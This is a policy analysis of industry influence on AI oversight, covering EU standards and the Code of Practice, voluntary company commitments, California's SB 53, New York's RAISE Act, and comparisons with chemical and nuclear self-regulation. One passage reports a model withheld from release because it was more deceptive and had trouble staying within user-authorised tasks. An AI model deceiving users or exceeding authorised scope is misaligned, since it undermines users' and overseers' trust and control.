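Some evidence suggests that the largest companies do not simply control standard-setting. The convenor of the working group drafting the risk-management standard comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, though small firms may want light requirements too. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that global companies wanted European standards as close as possible to international ones, but they did not get this on quality management. The Commission rejected the existing international standard as unsuitable for the Act, partly because it rested on a different understanding of risk, and JTC 21 wrote a new one.

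### The delays

EN 18286, the quality-management standard, covers how a provider organises and documents its work and is the first standard to gain legal effect under the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision to recognise it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The risk-management standard is further behind. Germany's standards body, DIN, took comments on the draft until 11 November (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

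The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices that already have their own EU safety laws. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in those products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons.

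A private committee was late finishing the standards, which helped postpone the Act by a year or more. Consensus rules let any determined participant slow a draft, and a company that disliked the Act could gain from doing so. Nobody has shown that companies delayed the work on purpose, and many wanted the standards soon because it was unclear how to comply without them.

To catch up, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that some AI standards could skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. If the risk-management standard takes this route, CEN and CENELEC will consider a consumer group's objection to the missing risk levels only after publishing the standard. They call the measure exceptional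 and temporary.

### The case for the system and its safeguards

The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications requires people who know how AI systems work, many of whom work in industry. It rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because the rules would exclude anyone employed by an AI provider. Companies are also the main users of the standards and can point out requirements that nobody could meet. Schuck's defence of delegation also applies, since the legislators who wrote "acceptable" in Article 9 could hardly have listed the right tests for every kind of system.

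EU law is meant to leave the final decision to public authorities. In 1958 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the authority in charge of the coal and steel market could not give private bodies wide discretion. The Court has never struck down the standards system on this ground, and the Commission's power to refuse a standard is a large part of the system's legal defence. In *Consumers' Research*, the US Supreme Court used similar reasoning to uphold a private company's role in setting telephone charges.

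The Commission's review seems substantive. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they may advise but not vote or draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their scope and level of detail. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after it is published. The Commission may also write its own "common specifications" if the standards are inadequate, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

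Two court rulings give the public some further protection. In 2016, in a dispute over stone used in an Irish building, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In 2024 it held that the public therefore has a right to see such standards, which CEN and CENELEC's members normally sell. The Commission reads the second ruling narrowly, saying that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the court has not decided this point. For now, people who read a standard cannot find out who asked for its provisions.

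The EU also funds groups that could not otherwise afford to take part in standard-setting. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 to an environmental coalition and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. The money covers work on standards of every kind, from toys to machinery. With this support, ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and the trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The Commission concedes that long procedures and high costs still make it hard for such groups to take part.

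Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the process was neither open nor balanced. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, finds no maladministration and concludes that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. It also encourages the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The decision does not settle how much influence companies have inside the committee.

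### The Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The EU wanted guidance on these sooner than a standards committee could provide it, so the Commission's AI Office organised a code of practice.

The office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the process, which began in September 2024 and produced three drafts before the final text in July 2025. Participants sent written comments and attended meetings of four working groups. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that the developers' access weakened the rules. The Act itself lets the AI Office invite developers to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society groups and academics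 "may support the process".

Birhane and colleagues say that the Code "was diluted at each stage until protections for human rights were made optional". The drafts support only part of this claim. The safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, lists dangers that every signatory must treat as systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect the EU as a whole. The first draft's list included large-scale discrimination.

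| Version | Treatment of large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | On the compulsory list |
| December 2024 | Still on the compulsory list |
| March 2025 | On a list of risks to consider, at the developer's choice |
| July 2025 (final) | Not on the compulsory list, but developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks |

The March draft weakened this protection, which the second draft had left intact. The final text partly restored it by requiring signatories to look for such risks, but each signatory still decides whether the risks it finds are systemic. The four risks left on the compulsory list are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

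Industry may have caused the March change, but there is also a legal argument for it. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination arguably falls outside that definition because much simpler software can discriminate too. Large companies failed to get what they wanted on outside testing. Google's head of global affairs publicly criticised a requirement for it in February 2025, but the March draft and the final Code both kept one. A company can avoid the requirement if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find a qualified tester after searching for one.

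By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. This objection is some evidence that the Code is stricter than companies would have chosen, though Meta may also have wanted to discourage further regulation.

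Signing the Code has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard. A developer can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it is not presumed to comply. The July 2026 amendments confirmed this and removed the Commission's power to approve codes by a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

The Code also leaves important decisions to its signatories. Each company sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, much as a provider would under the draft risk-management standard. Even some of the procedural duties are unclear. One commitment requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how to interpret that commitment, drawing partly on practice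 in other safety-critical industries to fill the gaps.

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, and they at least let it demand answers. By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### The American framework

The closest American equivalent is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework that Congress told NIST to develop in a 2020 statute and that NIST published in January 2023. More than 240 organisations, including companies, universities and civil society groups, commented on its drafts. The framework advises organisations to set up internal rules for AI, work out where a system could cause harm, measure the risks and manage them. Like the draft European standard, it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

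The main difference is legal effect. Following NIST's framework gives a company no protection under federal law, and ignoring it brings no federal penalty. NIST's staff wrote the text themselves and published the comments they received, so outsiders can trace more of its history than they can for a JTC 21 standard.

A voluntary text can acquire legal force, as the workplace safety standards did in 1971. A 2025 Texas law gives companies a defence if they find and deal with their own violations through an internal review while substantially following NIST's guidance on generative AI. NIST's AI framework is also open to political pressure. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from it. A president can get such an order issued more easily than an industry group could.

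### How well Lowi's pattern fits

European AI standards fit Lowi's four steps better than American testing does. The AI Act specifies what a provider must do more precisely than the laws Lowi attacked, but it sets only a general goal for how safe the result must be. The standards committee, JTC 21, then negotiates the terms among organised groups. Unlike Lowi's agencies, the Commission mostly watches while others negotiate, although it can reject the outcome. The third step, in which private terms gain public force, has already happened with EN 18286. Unlike the committees whose standards OSHA adopted, JTC 21's members know that their work will have legal effect.

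There is less evidence on the fourth step, because the requirements do not apply until the end of 2027 and few companies depend on them yet. But the July 2026 law requires the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together, and under its preamble these should build on the published AI standards. New legislation is already starting from the existing terms, as Lowi predicted. CEN and CENELEC also have an interest in keeping drafts confidential and selling the finished standards.

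Some of the EU's safeguards would not have reassured Lowi. Paying consumer groups and unions to take part makes the bargaining fairer, but Lowi criticised the idea that government should correct the balance among groups instead of making the rule itself. In November 2026, the forum that advises the Commission on the Act likewise elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones. Juridical democracy would require the European Parliament and the member states to decide how much risk is acceptable, at least for uses such as hiring where they already know what they want to prevent.

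Of these arrangements, harmonised standards most closely match Lowi's pattern, but capture is not proven, because nobody has shown that JTC 21 moved a standard away from a stated public interest because companies wanted it to. Companies can also reject a standard and still comply with the law, whereas the worst feature of the American industry codes of the 1930s was that they were binding. The Code of Practice is a weaker match because independent experts drafted it and companies chose whether to sign.

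The closest match therefore concerns hiring software and medical devices more than frontier models. That could change, because the Act lets developers of general-purpose models rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard for those models exists. Following that standard would give them a presumption of compliance, which the Code does not provide.

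## Voluntary commitments and laws built on company safety policies

Developers of frontier models could choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and most of their other safety promises are voluntary too. Since 2023 they have made three main sets of promises to governments. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks.

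### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, accepted eight commitments that the Biden administration had brokered. Eight more signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the terms. The companies would have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangers, share information about risks with governments and one another, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. They would also protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Some of the wording was much looser. For example, companies would "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children.

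The text set no penalty for breaking a promise, and Fortune (2023) noted that it did not specify who would audit the companies. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken promise as deceiving consumers, but it would first have to show what the company had promised. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. No such federal regulations exist, so by their own terms the commitments still apply.

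The British and South Korean governments announced a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The 16 companies that signed included Zhipu AI from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy" a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

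That is the strongest promise in any of the three sets, but each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate". It may also change its approach if it publicly explains why. A company that breaks the promise faces no penalty. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

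On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the third set, the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, now including Britain and Japan, but only nine companies. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which explains the extra governments but not why the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed.

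The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways of shutting a model down, even during training. They also promised to support outside testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company that allows little outside testing today could therefore argue that it need not change anything. All the signatories committed to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A government could meet that condition by recognising a standard the companies had written themselves.

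The Paris Call sets no common limit on risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. The Call mentions the Seoul commitments as groundwork but does not repeat their promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

### Compliance with the White House commitments

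In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

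The companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, Anthropic got 80 and Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven of them scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it reports.) The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34 percent. The best was labelling AI-generated images and audio, with 92 percent, though companies that made no such models received full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 percent.

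A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. Companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights, so the lowest score, for weight security, is also the least reliable. Every company reported what its models could do, which produced high scores, but they would probably have done that anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues did not measure how the companies would have behaved without the commitments, so the scores cannot show that the commitments changed anything.

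### What the safety frameworks contain

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

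Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any way to measure them. The EU's AI Act also leaves "acceptable" undefined. Most companies scored near zero on plans to look for dangers that nobody has yet identified, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many companies wrote in their frameworks only that they "may consider" a step as important as pausing development.

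The benchmark is open to dispute because it comes from earlier work at SaferAI, which employs the researchers, and measures a very young industry against the practices of much older ones. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice found among its competitors would score 51 percent. That figure is harder to dismiss because it counts only commitments that at least one developer has already made.

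These scores measure the commitments in the documents, and it is much less clear whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outside checks on compliance remain limited, partly because little information is public and there is no standard way to audit it.

### Weakened promises and withheld models

The Seoul text let companies revise their approach if they explained the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined twelve framework revisions by seven developers. Of the 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The developers also added 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, the share of changes that weakened a framework falls to just under half.

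Zhu then checked how well developers' own accounts of their revisions described the changes. For 64 percent of the changes, the account did not identify what had changed and in which direction. For 30 percent, it did not even mention the general subject. Companies were more likely to leave out changes that weakened their policies than changes that strengthened them. xAI published no account of any of its revisions.

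Google DeepMind had set one of its danger thresholds at AI that substantially accelerates research, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version removed the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and left this out of its twelve-item list of changes.

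Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework was the largest revision in the study. Of its 86 changes, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment and 26 added one. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening the commitments it had made without waiting for competitors to do the same. It did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

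A looser promise can be more sensible if the original was unworkable, and Zhu does not claim that companies hid changes on purpose. The evidence also needs an independent check, because no second person has coded the documents. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks, and Zhu settled the disputed cases.

Companies have also held models back at some cost to themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. Anthropic had also held back Mythos in April.

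No US law required either decision, which is good evidence that the companies' policies are more than publicity. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it. If it had decided the other way, outsiders might never have learned about the decision. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### California's SB 53

California was the first state to pass a law aimed at frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It replaced a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The earlier bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

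The legislature based the Act on what companies were already doing. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) quotes its finding that major developers had voluntarily made frameworks "an industry best practice" but that their reporting was not always consistent or sufficient. The Act therefore requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the text on Counsel Stack. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that a revenue threshold of $500 million a year determines which developers count as large.

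| Subject | What SB 53 fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | A single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage | How much of this risk to accept |
| Danger thresholds | The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses them | Where to set them |
| Outside testing | The framework must describe how the company uses it | How much to use |
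| Changes to the framework | The company must publish them with a justification within 30 days | What to change |
| Safety incidents | The company must report them to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Whether an event fits the legal definition, at least at first |

A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires it to describe and justify each type of redaction, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the full text for five years. California's attorney general enforces the Act (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Fines run up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as such a violation.

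Suppose a company's framework states that it will not release a model that gives amateurs "significant" help in making a pathogen. If the company's tests showed that a model exceeded that threshold and it released the model anyway, the attorney general could sue. But the attorney general could not use SB 53 to argue that the company had set the wrong threshold. The company could also change the threshold before the release, as long as it published the revised framework and its reason for the change on time.

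### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores became a target of the AI industry's super PAC because of his bill, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred a developer from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", a rule that SB 53 lacks. Technology companies and investors lobbied against the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it.

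The amendments removed the ban and replaced much of the bill with terms close to California's. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 only California's law is in force.

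This is a better candidate for corrosive capture than most in AI policy, because a specific rule that the industry opposed was dropped. But Hochul had other reasons to want the change. Matching California spared companies from having to follow two sets of rules, and the White House was preparing to challenge state AI laws in court. Proving capture would require showing that the lobbying made an appreciable difference and that the ban would have served the public better than its replacement. The ban's "unreasonable risk" standard was also too vague to be the kind of clear rule Lowi wanted.

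### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves, with mixed results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Four years later the American chemical manufacturers' association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes, and made it a condition of membership.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared the amounts of toxic chemicals released by members' plants and other chemical plants. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. At that time, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association had not expelled anyone for ignoring them. King and Lenox concluded that an industry will struggle to regulate itself without explicit sanctions. However, two 2013 papers by Shanti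 Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that the programme greatly reduced members' accidents, even though it raised their pollution. Accidents cost plants money and get into the news, so companies had their own reasons to prevent them.

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a reactor belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The public does not see the grades, but chief executives see how their plants compare with the others. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute a success. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The government's Nuclear Regulatory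 Commission also tightened its rules after 1979, so the institute was not solely responsible for the drop. The institute has also missed serious faults, including acid corrosion that had eaten almost through the top of a reactor vessel in Ohio by 2002.

Rees shows how much the institute depended on the government. For years the institute complained about poor management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's top executives left.

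The nuclear institute had several advantages over Responsible Care. Its inspectors visited the plants, and they were backed by a regulator that could shut down reactors. The industry's insurer required membership and took the grades into account. Most operators had local monopolies, so they could share safety information without losing customers. They also believed that another bad accident at any plant could end nuclear power nationwide.

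AI developers have only part of this. Few operate at the frontier, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But they compete hard for customers and staff, no industry body inspects and grades them, and no US agency licenses their models. In these respects they are closer to the chemical companies of the 1990s. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's results suggest that such companies may still work hard to prevent a spectacular accident while doing less about harms that are harder to see.

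### How closely the laws follow Lowi's pattern

Most of Lowi's pattern is missing from the White House, Seoul and Paris commitments. No legislature delegated any power, and the companies gained no public authority over anyone else.

SB 53 comes closer to the kind of delegation Lowi criticised. The legislature defined the catastrophes it wanted to prevent but not how much risk of them is acceptable. The agencies Lowi described bargained over such questions. Under SB 53, each developer decides alone and the state enforces that decision, so officials have even less say over the terms than those agencies had.

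The resemblance is limited because the industry codes of the 1930s bound firms that had never agreed to them, whereas a framework binds only the company that wrote it. SB 53 also originated outside the industry. A California legislative analysis lists the bill's sources as the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed.

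The law gives companies an incentive to promise less, because it punishes them for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one. There is no clear sign yet that they are responding this way. In Zhu's data, 78 percent of the changes to existing commitments were weakenings in the six revisions before the Act took effect and 72 percent in the six afterwards, but twelve revisions are too few to be conclusive. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into a separate document that closely follows the Act's wording, which may make them easier to enforce.

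The existing terms have already shaped later legislation, as Lowi predicted. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. New York then adopted much of it in place of a stricter rule. SB 53 also requires frameworks to describe how developers incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so a practice that developers agree on among themselves can become the standard for all of them.

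### Disclosure as a step towards stricter rules

Supporters of these laws can reply that legislators must see what companies do before they can write good rules. California's legislature left room for later rules. In its findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it anticipates that smaller developers may one day need legislation too. In Congress, two proposals from 2026 would go beyond disclosure. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that the House draft of June would have licensed independent organisations to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would require large developers to undergo such an assessment every six months. Neither had become law by the end of November.

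The chemical industry offers stronger support for this reply. King and Lenox could compare plants only because a 1986 federal law made the plants report their toxic releases. The first national totals, published in 1989, showed that plants were releasing more than two billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year. Members of Congress cited the figures while rewriting the Clean Air Act, and the 1990 version set binding limits. The disclosure law had helped to produce stricter rules, and its data later showed that a voluntary programme was weak.

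Every chemical plant had to report the same thing in the same unit, pounds released, but under SB 53 each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, so nobody can compare two companies from their frameworks alone. The incident reports may be more useful because the Act defines what an incident is, but they are exempt from California's public records law. The public will see only anonymised totals, in annual reports that the state's emergency services office must produce from 2027.

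## Ways to limit industry control of AI oversight

SB 53 lets each developer decide how to test its models. A legislature that wanted to decide more itself could require developers to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities before release. It might write that duty in any of these forms:

- Reasonable steps: "A developer shall take reasonable steps to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it."
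- Fixed rule: "A developer shall not release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until it has run the tests listed in this Act."
- Bounded delegation: "The agency shall decide by rule which models need testing and how, considering what the models can do and whether outsiders can check the results. It shall issue rules within six months and review them every six months. This power expires after three years."

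An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Legislators use the number of operations as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists.

### Two years of fast technical change

The fixed rule becomes outdated quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate held for two years, developers could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10²⁵. The rule would then let them release an equally dangerous model without testing it.

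The rule would also cover companies that legislators never had in mind. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs were growing at least fourfold a year. A company growing at that pace from 10²⁵ operations would reach 1.6 × 10²⁶ in two years, even if it was still well behind the leaders. *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, warns that California's threshold could cover more developers in this way.

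Under the fixed rule, the legislature makes the main choice, and a prosecutor has to prove only how many operations the developer used and whether it ran the tests. But the operation count comes from the developer's own records, and a developer near the threshold can design a model to stay below it. One method is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. New York's original RAISE bill covered some distilled models, but the amended definition does not mention them. Courts also cannot correct the threshold if it is out of date.

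A duty to take reasonable steps adapts better, since a test that was adequate in the first year may be inadequate by the third. But the duty gives discretion first to the developer and later to a court, often after someone has been hurt. The attorney general would have to prove what a careful developer would have done, probably by relying on experts who had worked in the industry. Courts do not have to accept common practice as good enough, however. In 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for the loss of two barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried radios at the time.

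The duty of care in the Senate draft that Stan describes would raise the same problem unless Congress or an agency defined it. New York's governor objected that the original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version gives more detail about what companies must publish but not about how safe their models must be.

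Bounded delegation gives most of the discretion to the agency, which could lower the threshold at its next review. It also gives companies four chances to bargain in two years, during the first rulemaking and at each of the three reviews. In the United States, someone harmed by the rule could sue the agency for missing a deadline or ignoring one of the criteria. Companies can usually show harm more easily than citizens' groups can, so the legislature would have to give those groups an explicit right to sue. Even then, a federal court would require a concrete injury.

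The expiry date also helps companies that dislike the rules, because stopping the legislature from renewing them is much easier than passing a law. A legislature can reduce this danger by deciding in advance what happens if nobody acts. In 1984 Congress told the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste in stages, and made it illegal to bury a type of waste if the EPA missed the deadline for that type. Companies that relied on landfills therefore wanted the standards on time. The EPA, which often missed ordinary deadlines, largely met these.

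For AI, the fixed rule could serve as the fallback. If the agency issued no rule or its power expired, developers would have to run the tests listed in the statute on any model above 10²⁶ operations. This would preserve much of what Lowi wanted from juridical democracy, because the legislature would have made a real decision, but the agency could still improve on it. The House draft of June 2026 has an expiry date that would work against industry. Its ban on state laws would lapse after three years, according to Roll Call, unless Congress renewed it, so companies that wanted a single national rulebook would have to press for renewal.

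### Who can change a threshold

The actual laws on frontier models combine elements of these forms.

| Law | Threshold in operations | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or member states object |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The legislature, after yearly reports from the oversight office |

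The EU's threshold creates only a presumption that a model belongs in the strict category. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but can argue that its model does not belong in that category. The Commission can also put a smaller model there if it is equally capable, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This solves much of the problem of efficient small models, but gives officials more to negotiate over.

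The Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, as the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out. As of July 2026, the text still had the original figure. Because "when necessary" sets no deadline, it would be hard to prove that the Commission was late. Its power to make such changes lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the member states object. The expiry date therefore doesn't force a decision, which is what Lowi wanted expiry dates to do.

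California's Department of Technology must assess the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs it to prefer definitions that are simple, that let developers know in advance whether the law covers them, and that outsiders can verify. These are good criteria for limiting private bargaining, though they favour counting operations over testing what a model can do. The department invited public comments until June 2026 and warned contributors in its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* that it might publish their comments with their names.

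But the department can only recommend. If the legislature acted on the first report during 2027, an ordinary statute would take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. At Epoch AI's rate, the computation needed to match a given model would fall eightfold in those two years. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the Act's purposes, so companies that won a narrow federal definition could argue for the same one in California.

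### Public-interest groups with formal powers

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argue that regulators often get better results by cooperating with companies than by punishing every fault, but that the familiarity that makes cooperation possible also makes capture easier. They propose tripartism, which adds a public-interest group as a third party. The group can see everything the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations, and can sue or prosecute a company on the same terms as the regulator. A company would then gain little by winning over an official, because the group could expose the deal or bring the case itself. Other groups could compete to replace one that grew too close to the companies.

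Coal mining offers some evidence. US law lets miners' representatives accompany safety inspectors and request inspections, and unions help miners use these rights. The legal scholar Alison Morantz (2013) estimated that unionised mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths than comparable non-union mines. Unions also train miners and protect those who complain, so the inspection rights may account for only part of the difference.

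AI oversight has no arrangement this strong. European consumer and union representatives have seats on the committee that writes AI standards, but they cannot prosecute a company. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* rules out private lawsuits under its provisions. A member of the public can report a safety incident to the new office, which "may" review it.

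Tripartism would also be harder to run for AI than for mines. Miners can see a cracked roof, but few people outside the developers can judge whether a test for bioweapons knowledge is sound. The group would need expert staff and probably security clearances. Choosing the group would be difficult too, because an organisation that fears loss of control over AI would want officials to spend their time differently from one that fights discrimination. Developers' employees come closest to the miners' position because they work where the danger is, though many also own shares in the company.

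### Levies

Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding to protect against industry influence. New York will instead require each large developer to pay a share of the cost of running the state's oversight office. Each large developer must also file a statement of ownership every two years or face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The cost to each developer could be small. If the office cost $10 million a year, as the federal testing centre does, and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, or at most 0.4 percent of revenue for a company large enough to fall under the Act. With this funding, the office would not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money, and legislators friendly to industry would have a harder time underfunding it.

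Experience with drugs and banks suggests that the details of a levy matter a great deal. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. The agency used the money to hire reviewers, and approvals became much faster. But the fees expire every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals, including deadlines for decisions, with the industry. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times.

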